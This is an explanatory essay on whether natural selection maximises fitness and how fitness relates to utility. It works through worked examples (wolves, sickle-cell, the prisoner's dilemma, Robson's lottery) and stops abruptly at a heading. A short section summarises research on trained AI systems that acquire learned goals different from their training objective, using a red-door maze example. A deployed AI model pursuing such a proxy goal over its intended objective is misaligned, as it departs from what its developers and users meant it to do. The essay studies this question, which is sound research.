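# Fitness maximisation, utility maximisation and what evolution suggests about the goals of trained systems

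## What fitness, utility and training objectives are

Most people, including newborn babies, like sweet food. Biologists usually explain this by pointing out that sugar carries calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so an animal that ate whatever tasted sweet mostly ate well. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, name fruit and honey as the main natural sources and note that highly concentrated sweet foods entered the human diet only recently. People now refine sugar from cane and beet, make artificial sweeteners that trigger the same taste, and produce antifreeze, which is also sweet and kills many dogs.

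Natural selection produced the taste for sweetness because it led to food and, through food, to surviving offspring. But the taste itself leads to anything sweet. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked whether things selected by a criterion come to pursue that criterion or something that merely went along with it. The criterion is reproductive success for evolved creatures and a score chosen by engineers for trained AI systems. Some researchers argue that a trained system may likewise end up with a goal other than its score.

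### Natural selection

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version of these conditions: individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others, either immediately or in later generations. In Charles Darwin's example, long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, and their pups have long legs too.

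Suppose that 10 wolves in a population of 100 have long legs. Each of them leaves three surviving pups, every other wolf leaves two, and pups inherit their leg length from a single parent (a simplification, since wolves have two parents). The next generation then has 30 long-legged wolves and 180 others, so the long-legged share rises from 10% to 14%. It reaches 20% a generation later, and then 27%. Long legs become more common because they helped wolves leave more surviving pups in the previous generation, not because of any benefit they might bring later.

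Lewontin's conditions are a good outline, though philosophers have found exceptions. A variant that leaves no more offspring than its rivals but breeds in half the time will still spread. Selection can also keep a population from changing. For example, if each of two variants does better when it is the rarer one, their proportions can become stable.

### Fitness

Fitness is a measure of the expected reproductive success of a trait, a genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) or an organism in a given environment. A thick coat that raises a wolf's fitness in the snow may lower it in a desert.

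Fitness is defined by an organism's expected number of offspring because using the actual number would cause two problems. First, as Ramsey and Pence observe in *Fitness*, the claim that fitter organisms out-reproduce less fit ones would only mean that organisms which reproduce more reproduce more, which explains nothing. Second, the definition would leave no room for luck. If lightning killed the faster of two wolves before it bred, any pups would make the slower wolf the fitter one, and biologists could no longer tell selection apart from genetic drift, which is change in a population by chance.

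Since the late 1970s, many philosophers have treated fitness as a disposition, which an organism can have without ever showing it, just as salt is soluble even if it never touches water. An organism with a 0.2 chance of leaving no offspring, a 0.5 chance of leaving two and a 0.3 chance of leaving four has an expected number of offspring of 2.2, even if it dies without leaving any.

But the average number of offspring does not always predict which variant will spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of one organism that has two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three, so both average two. If parents die after breeding and their offspring inherit the pattern, the steady line quadruples in two years (2 × 2) while the fluctuating line only triples (1 × 3), and the gap compounds. Philosophers still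 disagree about how to fit such cases into one formula. Some doubt that fitness causes anything and regard it as a statistical summary of births and deaths.

### Inclusive fitness

A worker honey bee spends her life feeding her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own. If fitness counts only an organism's own expected offspring, hers is zero, and it is hard to explain how her behaviour evolved. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained this in 1964 with inclusive fitness, which counts all the offspring that result from an organism's actions, including those born to others.

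Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* explains how to calculate inclusive fitness in two steps. The first is to subtract the offspring an organism owes to help from others from its total number of offspring. The second is to add the extra offspring that others have because of its help, each weighted by relatedness. If an animal has three young, one of which it owes to a neighbour's help, and it helps the neighbour raise one more in return, its inclusive fitness is 2 + *r*, where *r* is its relatedness to the neighbour. If the neighbour is a full sibling, *r* is 1/2 and the total is 2.5. Without the subtraction, offspring that exist because of help would be counted twice, once for the parent and once for the helper.

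The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the usual values of *r* as 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, and 1/8 for full cousins. Rubin adds that *r* strictly measures genetic similarity relative to the whole population, because help raises a gene's share only if it reaches carriers of that gene more often than non-carriers.

Hamilton's rule follows. Selection favours a social trait when

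*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the actor and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more passes the test, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Doing the same for a cousin fails it, at 3/8.

Few biologists have measured all three terms of Hamilton's rule (relatedness, benefit and cost) in the wild. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) did so in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, which covers a small woodland bird near Sheffield that the team had followed since 1994. Most nests fail, usually because of predators, and some of the birds that lose a brood late in the season feed the nestlings of another pair. A helper's average relatedness to the brood was 0.16, and each helper added about 0.292 surviving sons to it. Multiplying the two gives a benefit of 0.0467, which a small gain in the father's survival raises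 to 0.0479. The cost, through the helper's lower chance of surviving to breed again, was 0.0287. This is well below the benefit, so the rule holds.

The margin is less secure than it looks because the cost and benefit estimates are both uncertain. Failed breeders that helped survived no worse than those with no relatives to help, and the team arrived at a cost only by assuming that this comparison group included some weaker birds. At the bottom of the benefit's 95% confidence interval, 0.11 sons, the total benefit drops to about 0.019 and Hamilton's rule fails, though the central estimate still supports it. The birds don't calculate these costs and benefits. They recognise kin by calls learned while growing up, and a fair number of them feed unrelated chicks.

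### Utility

Utility is a concept from decision theory, the study of how beliefs, preferences and choices are related. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices can be described as picking the option with the highest expected value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds one from holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. To find Bangkok's number, offer a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the odds until the person no longer minds whether she gets the lottery ticket or a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. The expected utility of the lottery is each prize's utility times its probability, summed:

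1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Bangkok's utility is therefore also 3/4. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and these numbers would describe the person's preferences equally well.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a short list of consistency conditions. One condition, transitivity, requires that anyone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A. Someone who breaks this condition may swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, which leaves her with A again and less money.

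None of this requires a feeling or a conscious aim. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes a debate among philosophers over whether utility also refers to something in the mind, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On the second view, a biologist can ask whether a bee's choices fit a utility function without deciding what the bee feels or intends. This view also makes it easy to see how utility and fitness can rank options differently. Someone who reliably picks a diet drink over milk has a utility function that ranks the diet drink higher, even though milk would have added more to a hungry ancestor's fitness.

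### Training

A neural network is a large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Engineers choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring the output, and run a learning algorithm that automatically adjusts the parameters to improve the score.

The usual training algorithm is gradient descent. A toy network might have a single parameter *w*, which multiplies its input. If the right output for the input 2 is 6 and *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent changes *w* by a small fraction of the slope, in the direction that reduces the error. With a fraction of 0.05, the first step raises *w* to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76, and the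 second raises *w* to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. In a real network, the algorithm calculates a slope for every parameter and adjusts all the parameters at once, over a great many examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. It suits the many tasks where nobody can supply the right output but somebody can judge the result. The system acts, a program or a person scores what happened, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions which tended to precede high scores become more likely. The objective is the expected return, which is the average total reward the system collects. Chatbot developers commonly train a network to predict the next word of a text, then reinforce the answers that score well.

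The term "reward" is slightly misleading. The reward is a number that the algorithm uses to change the network's parameters, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it anywhere, just as a wolf need not keep count of its pups.

### The criterion and the goal

A selection criterion is whatever a selecting process rewards, which is fitness in evolution and the objective in training. A learned goal is what the resulting creature or system itself pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between a system's purpose, which comes from the process that shaped it, and the goal, if any, that it pursues.

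Many things selected for producing a result do not themselves pursue it. A manufacturer keeps the thermostat design that holds a room at a steady temperature and drops the designs that fail to, but the device may be just a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Engineers speak of its target temperature, which is a goal in a limited sense, but the strip doesn't compare alternatives. If a candle warms the strip, the heating will stay off even if the house freezes. Similarly, a plant grows towards the light because its ancestors with that habit left more seed. It follows a rule that selection preserved, but it has no plan to leave seed.

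People follow such rules too, but they can also imagine several courses of action, predict the results of each and choose the one they like best. This lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past. Hubinger and colleagues give the examples of building computers and deciding not to have children.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A network that becomes an optimiser through training is a trained optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. The definition concerns what goes on inside a system because a test of behaviour alone would be too easy to pass. Even a bottle cap's behaviour fits a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the cap does and 0 to anything else. It is less certain that internal search is the right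 criterion, since according to the paper itself, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example for machines that resembles the taste for sugar. An agent learns to run mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors earns the same reward in training as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents go to different places.

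Schulz (2014) argues in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* that selection works by small successive improvements to the traits a population already has, while an agent that maximises utility picks the best of all the options open to it. This makes "maximise" ambiguous. "Evolution maximises fitness" may mean only that the fitter of the existing variants tends to spread, or it may mean that organisms end up with the best possible design, which is a much stronger claim.

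## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Ecology textbooks often state that natural selection maximises fitness. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change over generations, doubt that anyone can justify this. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, asks whether the two fields can be reconciled, and first separates four claims that the phrase might express.

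### Four claims

Each of Birch's claims is about either a population's mean fitness or the fitness of each organism, and about either where evolution stops or which way it moves. Evolution stops at an equilibrium, where the frequencies of alleles (the variants of a gene) no longer change. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

- MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium): A population is in stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a peak, so that any change in allele frequencies would lower it.
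- MAX-B (mean fitness, change): Outside equilibrium, natural selection reliably changes allele frequencies in ways that raise mean fitness, whether or not the population ever gets to a peak.
- MAX-C (individual fitness, equilibrium): A population is in stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the phenotype (its body and behaviour) that gives it the highest individual or inclusive fitness of all the biologically feasible options.
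- MAX-D (individual fitness, change): Outside equilibrium, natural selection reliably moves the population towards a state in which every organism has such a phenotype, whether or not it gets there.

The biologist Sewall Wright's picture of populations climbing a landscape of mean fitness combines MAX-A and MAX-B. Behavioural ecologists rely on MAX-C when they work out which strategy would serve an animal best and expect to find the animal using it. Comparing an evolved organism to an agent that maximises utility also requires MAX-C, because utility theory is about a single agent choosing among its own options.

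Birch argues in *Fitness maximization*, a companion paper, that none of the four claims entails any of the others. He uses sickle-cell anaemia to show that MAX-A can hold when MAX-C fails. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are resistant to it, while people with two copies have anaemia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.8 and people with two copies 0. If they mate at random, the allele settles at a frequency of one in six. Mean fitness is then about 0.83, and it would be lower at any other frequency, so MAX-A holds. But MAX-C fails, because only 28% of people have the fittest phenotype. Another 69% have no protection from malaria, and 3% have anaemia.

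### How mean fitness can fall

MAX-A and MAX-B both hold in the sickle-cell model because it meets strict conditions. Only one locus (a gene's place on a chromosome) affects fitness, mating is random, organisms differ only in how well they survive, and each genotype's fitness stays the same however common it becomes. If any of these conditions fails, MAX-A and MAX-B are no longer guaranteed to hold.

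The standard counterexample is a two-locus model that the statistician P. A. P. Moran published in 1964. Deakin (1973) reports in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* that Moran proved that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next, that populations do not generally settle at a peak of mean fitness, and that allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness.

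The cause is recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. In a simpler example than Moran's, organisms carry one copy of each gene. The first gene comes as A or a, the second as B or b. AB organisms have a fitness of 1 and ab organisms 0.9, but the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have only 0.5. The population starts out half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 0.95. Selection raises the AB share to about 53%, and the survivors then mate at random. About half of the matings are between an AB and an ab. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, half the offspring of those matings inherit a mismatched pair, so about a quarter of the new generation is mismatched. Mean fitness drops to 0.84, although the better alleles, A and B, have both become more common.

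Recombination does not change the frequency of any allele. Selection is the only process in the example that does, and MAX-B is a claim about what follows when selection changes allele frequencies. The example therefore bears on MAX-B even though it also involves recombination.

The example also helps to explain why Moran rejected the idea of a landscape. If A and B each have a frequency of 50%, mean fitness is 0.95 when A always occurs with B, but 0.725 when the genes are thoroughly mixed. A map of mean fitness against allele frequencies would therefore need two heights at the same point.

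Mean fitness still rises with two loci under some conditions. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) credits Warren Ewens with showing in 1969 that it rises if there is no epistasis, meaning that the effect of one gene on fitness does not depend on the other. The example above has strong epistasis, since B is better than b next to A but worse next to a. Mean fitness also rises in a simplified model, which *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection* (2017) describes as a good approximation when selection is fairly weak and the two loci are not closely linked.

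### The prisoner's dilemma

Mean fitness can fall without shuffling of genes if an organism's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs, each either cooperates or defects, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. Two cooperators get 3 offspring each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

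If the frequency of cooperators is *p*, a cooperator's expected number of offspring is 3*p*. A defector's is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + 4*p*. Defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + *p* at every frequency, and they take over. The mean fitness of the population is

*p* × 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

which falls all the way from 3 to 1 as cooperators disappear.

| Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
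|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (for the first defector) | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0 (for a lone cooperator) | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs of 5 and 0 cause the fall. In *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) point out that mean fitness never decreases in models of this kind if the payoffs are symmetric, meaning that whenever two types meet, both get the same. Without symmetry, a population can also settle permanently below its peak mean fitness. In their example, three types form a ring in which each helps the next to reproduce. With their numbers, the population always ends up with a mixture whose mean fitness is about 0.098, though a different mixture would give 0.101.

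Viruses can also face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoner's dilemma in an RNA virus*, Turner and Chao (1999) studied a virus that infects bacteria, both when many viruses shared each host cell and when few did. Viruses in a shared cell can use resources that others have produced. According to the Evolution textbook's *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one evolved strain was better than its ancestor at competing for these resources but worse at producing them. It beat the ancestor even when it was already common. Turner and Chao also let the two strains infect bacteria separately before mixing the infected cells, so that each virus shared its cell only with its own strain. Under these conditions, the evolved strain was less fit than the ancestor it could displace.

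A population of defectors is a stable equilibrium with the lowest mean fitness the game allows. Fitness minima also occur in a different kind of model, which biologists use to study how one population splits in two. In one example, birds compete most with others whose beaks are the same size. Medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful, so the population evolves towards medium beaks. But once almost every bird has a medium beak, a bird with a slightly larger or smaller one has less competition and does better. Selection has brought the population to the beak size with the lowest fitness of any nearby, and from there it may split into large-beaked and small-beaked groups. Models with these branching points are hard to reconcile with MAX-A, because selection takes the population to a local fitness minimum and not even to a local maximum.

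### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Defenders of MAX-B have often cited the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its traditional reading, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the population's additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that one could predict by adding up the average effects of the alleles each organism carries. Variance is never negative, so the theorem appears to guarantee that mean fitness never falls.

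That reading works for the wolves described earlier. Of these, 10% had long legs and left three pups each, while the rest left two. Their mean fitness is 2.1, with a variance of 0.09. When generations do not overlap, the increase under the theorem is the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.043. Mean fitness does rise by that amount, to 2.143.

But Moran's model and the prisoner's dilemma are also sound, and Fisher himself constructed a case in 1941 in which mean fitness falls. George Price proposed a way out of the contradiction in 1972. On his reading, the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, namely the change there would be if every allele kept its present average effect while the frequencies shifted. For a single locus, Birch writes this partial change as

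2 Σ (*P*′ᵢ − *P*ᵢ) βᵢ = σ² / *W*

Here *P*ᵢ and *P*′ᵢ are the frequencies of allele *i* in the old and new generations, βᵢ is the allele's average effect on fitness in the old generation, σ² is the additive genetic variance and *W* is the mean fitness. The factor of 2 comes from each organism carrying two copies of the gene. The total change is 2 Σ (*P*′ᵢβ′ᵢ − *P*ᵢβᵢ), where β′ᵢ is the allele's average effect in the new generation. If average effects stay the same, the two expressions are equal.

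In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitness of each type changes a great deal as the population changes. If half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5, defectors have a fitness of 3, and the mean is 2.25. A generation later, only a third of the population cooperates. If each type still had its old fitness, the mean would now be 2.5, which is the rise of 0.25 given by Fisher's fundamental theorem. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, so the fitness of cooperators has dropped to 1 and that of defectors to 2.33, and the mean is 1.89. The part of the change that the theorem leaves out is −0.61, more than twice the size of the part it includes.

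Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, divide the change in the same way and treat the part left out as a deterioration of the environment, Fisher's own term. On this view, selection always improves a population, but a worsening environment may undo the improvement. Birch objects that the environment in the prisoner's dilemma got worse because selection made defectors more common. If so, the partial change omits part of the effect of selection.

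The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests describing the partial change more narrowly, as the effect of selection in a constant environment. The "environment" must then include the other genes in the population, since their frequencies can alter an allele's average effect. Birch replies that this leaves the principle with nothing to apply to in the disputed cases, because if an allele's effect depends on gene frequencies, selection cannot act without changing the environment. The theorem doesn't establish MAX-B, but Birch accepts that it is true and may be useful in other ways. Ewens, for example, values the partial change because biologists can calculate it without knowing who mates with whom.

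### Organisms as maximising agents

Ecologists can predict what animals will do even if natural selection does not maximise fitness. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, imagines a herd in which fast zebras escape lions more often but kick up more dust, which lions use to find the herd. As fast runners take over, all the zebras do worse, yet an ecologist who predicted that fast running would evolve was right. Sober argues that such predictions are about which of the available phenotypes will outcompete the others, and do not require fitness to improve.

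Each defector is also doing the best it can given what the others do, because an organism that cooperated in a population of defectors would have no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. MAX-C is therefore consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, provided that "highest fitness" means highest given the behaviour of everyone else.

The biologist Alan Grafen calls this way of thinking the analogy of the individual as a maximising agent. The analogy does not require the organism to think. In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Wilson gives the example of a cactus, which biologists can treat as an agent that aims to survive and has adopted spines as its strategy. Grafen wanted to justify the analogy mathematically, and his Formal Darwinism project connects an equation for gene frequencies with economists' description of rational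 choice.

The first half is a form of the Price equation:

change in mean *p* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / mean *w*

In this equation, *w* is an organism's number of offspring and *p* is any number that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as how many copies of an allele they carry. Cov is covariance, which is positive if organisms with a high *p* tend to have more offspring. The equation therefore gives the rate at which an allele spreads when its carriers reproduce more. The other half of the project consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, expected fitness relative to the rest of the population.

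Grafen uses two concepts to link changes in gene frequency to optimisation. A population has scope for selection if some possible *p*, even one that matches no real gene, would be expected to change. It has potential for positive selection if some phenotype in the set is spreading or would spread if it were present. In 2002 he proved that a population has neither scope nor potential if and only if every organism has the best phenotype in the set. If all organisms are equally fit but fall short of the best, there is potential but no scope. If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.

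The 2002 proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all organisms face the same environment and that no organism affects another's fitness. In 2006 Grafen dropped the last assumption for social behaviour by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise. He did not extend the proofs to cases where fitness depends on how common a phenotype is. Other biologists have proposed doing so by treating the make-up of the population as part of the environment.

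Birch does not dispute the proofs, but he objects that a population can have neither scope nor potential for selection without being at a stable equilibrium, and can have both when it is at one. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium, yet some of its members are fitter than others, so there is scope for selection. If everyone instead had exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, all would have the best phenotype, and there would be neither scope nor potential. But if they mated at random, a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter none, so the next generation would not all have the best phenotype. Grafen's results therefore do not yield MAX-C as population geneticists would understand it.

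Grafen's results don't yield MAX-D either, because they hold even for populations that never come closer to an optimum. In some populations, three types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so each becomes common in turn and then gives way to the next, indefinitely. At every step the genes of the fitter organisms spread, as the Price equation requires, but the improvements don't accumulate.

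Grafen himself had drawn attention to the sickle-cell problem and conceded that it may cast doubt on the meaning and value of his results. Even so, he wrote in 2014 that "there is a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this claims too much, but he became more sympathetic in *Fitness maximization*, where he suggests reading Grafen as having redefined equilibrium so that a population with inferior phenotypes is not at equilibrium. On that reading MAX-C is true, but whether populations tend to reach such equilibria remains an open question. Either way, Grafen's work supports Hamilton's choice of inclusive fitness as the quantity that social animals should appear to maximise, which nobody could have taken for granted.

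### The streetcar theory

Grafen left mutation out of his models, but the biologist Peter Hammerstein's 1996 defence of MAX-C depends on it. Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the end of the line. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. The population could stay there for a long time, but a mutation might arise that protects people against malaria without causing anaemia in anyone. That mutation would spread, and the population would move on. The final stop is a state that no feasible mutation can upset. Hammerstein argued that it must be a Nash equilibrium, in which each organism has the best phenotype given what the others do.

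This makes MAX-C defensible as a claim about the long run. It doesn't support MAX-A, because the final stop may be a population of defectors. It doesn't support MAX-D either, because Hammerstein described the final stop without showing that populations reliably reach it. The necessary mutation may take a very long time to occur or may never occur, and the environment may change in the meantime. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who reached similar results, expected long-run optimality only where selection on a trait stays the same while a population moves slowly from one temporary stop to the next. They expected populations in newly colonised habitats to be at a temporary stop.

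Natural selection also plays a smaller role in the theory than it might appear to. Selection alone can leave a population at a temporary stop forever, because the population moves again only when a suitable mutation arises.

### One trait at a time

Birch concludes that biologists should stop looking for a universal principle and ask under what conditions selection maximises fitness. He accepts that some traits come close to the best feasible option. If traits get this close only under special conditions, those conditions probably held while such a trait was evolving, and biologists can look for evidence of them in the species' mating system, mutation rate and genetics. Okasha also concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that the case for it has to come from observation.

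Ecologists rarely know the genetics of the behaviour they study. They rely on what Grafen named the phenotypic gambit, a bet that they can explain a trait by its effects on fitness while ignoring the genes behind it. Birch thinks this is a good way to generate hypotheses and notes that it has produced many plausible ones. But he would not count such a hypothesis as knowledge until biologists had checked it against the trait's genetics.

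In a careful study of long-tailed tits near Sheffield, the researchers' central estimates satisfied Hamilton's rule, which is evidence that selection favours helping over not helping. To show that the birds maximise their inclusive fitness, the researchers would also have to compare helping with a failed breeder's other feasible options, such as feeding only close relatives. A bird that was better at recognising its kin might have higher inclusive fitness.

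## When evolved behaviour does not maximise expected utility

If selection has led every organism in a population to behave in the fittest way open to it, one might expect each organism's choices to fit a utility function whose values are given by fitness. In 1987, William Cooper described expected utilities as something like an organism's internal estimates of its own fitness. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) starts from the analogy that natural selection maximises fitness as a rational agent maximises utility. The biologist Allen Orr has drawn a similar connection.

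Schulz finds two claims in such statements. The first, here called the ranking claim, is that in many cases fitness and utility put an organism's options in the same order. The second, the role claim, is that biologists use fitness in the same way as economists use utility. If both are true, findings in one field carry over to the other. For example, the red knot, a shorebird, has to balance eating where it is against finding out where else there is food. If its choices strike the balance that utility theory prescribes, a biologist could infer that natural selection produced them.

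The argument for the ranking claim is that animals that want what is good for them tend to do it, so they leave more offspring, and if the offspring inherit those wants, the wants spread. Schulz allows for exceptions, especially in species with culture, where a taste for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even if it does harm. But he thinks there will often be some correlation between what animals want and what is good for them.

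Such a taste still fits a utility function, just as a preference for diet drinks over milk does. It would be more serious if no utility function could describe the fittest pattern of choice. Cooper came to think that this happens, concluding in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) that the behaviour evolutionary models predict does not always obey the norms of standard decision theory.

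### Cooperation and the choice of utility function

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the term "heuristic of personification" for the practice of treating organisms as fitness-maximising agents. In 1998 he used the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a counterexample. A player has more offspring by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so by the dominance principle of decision theory, a rational agent defects.

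Selection also favours defectors if organisms meet at random. But suppose that relatives live close together, so that three quarters of encounters are between organisms of the same type and the rest are random. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 87.5% of the time and has 2.625 offspring on average. A defector meets a cooperator only 12.5% of the time and has 1.5. Cooperation spreads, although the rational agent in the heuristic would defect.

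The heuristic fails here only if rational agents must follow the dominance principle. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given the act. The agent would then find that cooperating has an expected utility of 2.625 and defecting 1.5, and would cooperate, which is the behaviour selection favours. Defenders of the heuristic argue that, if expected utility is understood this way, the heuristic gives the right prediction wherever cooperation can evolve. Sober had anticipated this argument and made his conclusion conditional on the dominance principle. Jeffrey's theory is controversial because it can recommend an act that is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it. Here, cooperating is a sign that one has met another cooperator, but it does not change whom one has met.

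Another way to remove the conflict is to change what the agent wants. Okasha points out that evolution may produce individuals who care about their relatives' welfare. Suppose a player values another's offspring at 3/4 of the value of her own, which is the relatedness of full sisters among ants, bees and wasps. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 1.75. Cooperating is better in both cases, so an agent who follows the dominance principle cooperates.

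Neither solution requires natural selection to be an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, says Okasha often finds it useful to treat organisms as agents but is sceptical of treating selection as one. Veit agrees, because treating selection as an agent has too often led people to think it has a goal.

According to Birch's (2019) review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds many supposed examples of evolved irrationality unconvincing. The behaviour may maximise a utility function that counts benefits to relatives or includes a dislike of unequal shares. Other examples may be resolved by describing the options more carefully or refining the norm that the organism appears to break. But Okasha thinks that one kind of conflict, described by the economist Arthur Robson, is real.

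### Robson's lottery

Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) showed that selection in a changing environment can favour a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual. In Birch's version of the example, organisms of type A leave either 9 offspring or 1, and organisms of type B leave either 8 or 1, with equal probability in both cases. Type A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But all the A-types share one coin toss in each generation, so they all leave 9 or all leave 1, while each B-type has its own toss.

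The A-types face what economists call aggregate risk, which affects every organism at once, as a harsh winter does. The B-types face idiosyncratic risk, which affects each organism separately. Predation can be idiosyncratic, if the capture of one animal doesn't change its neighbour's chances. Most real risks are somewhere in between.

Idiosyncratic risk averages out in a large population. About half of the B-types leave 8 offspring and half leave 1, so their numbers multiply by about 4.5 each generation. The A-types' risk does not average out, because each generation is either good or bad for all of them. The table shows how many times larger each type becomes over ten generations, five good for the A-types and five bad, when both types start with equal numbers.

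| Generation | Shared toss | A-types | B-types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | bad | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | good | 81 | 91 |
| 4 | good | 729 | 410 |
| 5 | bad | 729 | 1,845 |
| 6 | bad | 729 | 8,304 |
| 7 | good | 6,561 | 37,367 |
| 8 | good | 59,049 | 168,151 |
| 9 | bad | 59,049 | 756,681 |
| 10 | bad | 59,049 | 3,405,063 |

The B-types started as half of the population and are now 98% of it. The final numbers depend on how many generations are good, not on the order of the tosses. The A-types need at least seven good generations out of ten to finish ahead, which has a 17% chance of happening. In 100 generations they need at least 69 good ones, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

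Yet the expected number of A-types after ten generations is higher, at 5¹⁰ (nearly 9.8 million) times the starting number, against 3.4 million times for the B-types. Rare runs of luck account for this. The chance of ten good generations in a row is only 1 in 1,024, but such a run would multiply the A-types by almost 3.5 billion, and it contributes more than a third of the average.

Biologists handle such cases with the geometric mean principle. The geometric mean of two equally likely numbers is the square root of their product, so for type A it is √(9 × 1) = 3. Ten multiplications by 3 give the 59,049 in the table. When fortunes vary between generations, the type with the highest geometric mean takes over in the long run. Idiosyncratic risk has to be averaged first, within each state of the environment. In logarithms, selection favours the type with the highest value of

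Σ *p*(*s*) log *r*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the environmental state *s*, and *r*(*s*) is the type's average number of offspring in that state. For type A this is ½ log 9 + ½ log 1, which equals log 3. For type B it is log(½ × 8 + ½ × 1), which equals log 4.5.

No utility function that depends only on an organism's own number of offspring and rises with that number can produce a preference for B. For the individual, A gives an even chance of 9 or 1 offspring and B gives an even chance of 8 or 1, so an organism that would rather have 9 offspring than 8 must prefer A, however much it dislikes risk. Decision theorists say that A stochastically dominates B, meaning that the chance of having at least a given number of offspring is never lower with A, and for some numbers it is higher.

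The conflict arises only when organisms face both kinds of risk. Okasha notes that if all risk is idiosyncratic, organisms that maximise expected utility make the fittest choices when utility equals the number of offspring. If all risk is aggregate, they do so when utility equals the logarithm of that number. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that populations with logarithmic utility almost certainly displace those with any other preference. This appears to give an evolutionary basis to the logarithmic utility function that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, but Okasha points out that the result holds only for purely aggregate risk. When both kinds are present, the organism would need a different utility function for each.

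### Preferences that reverse

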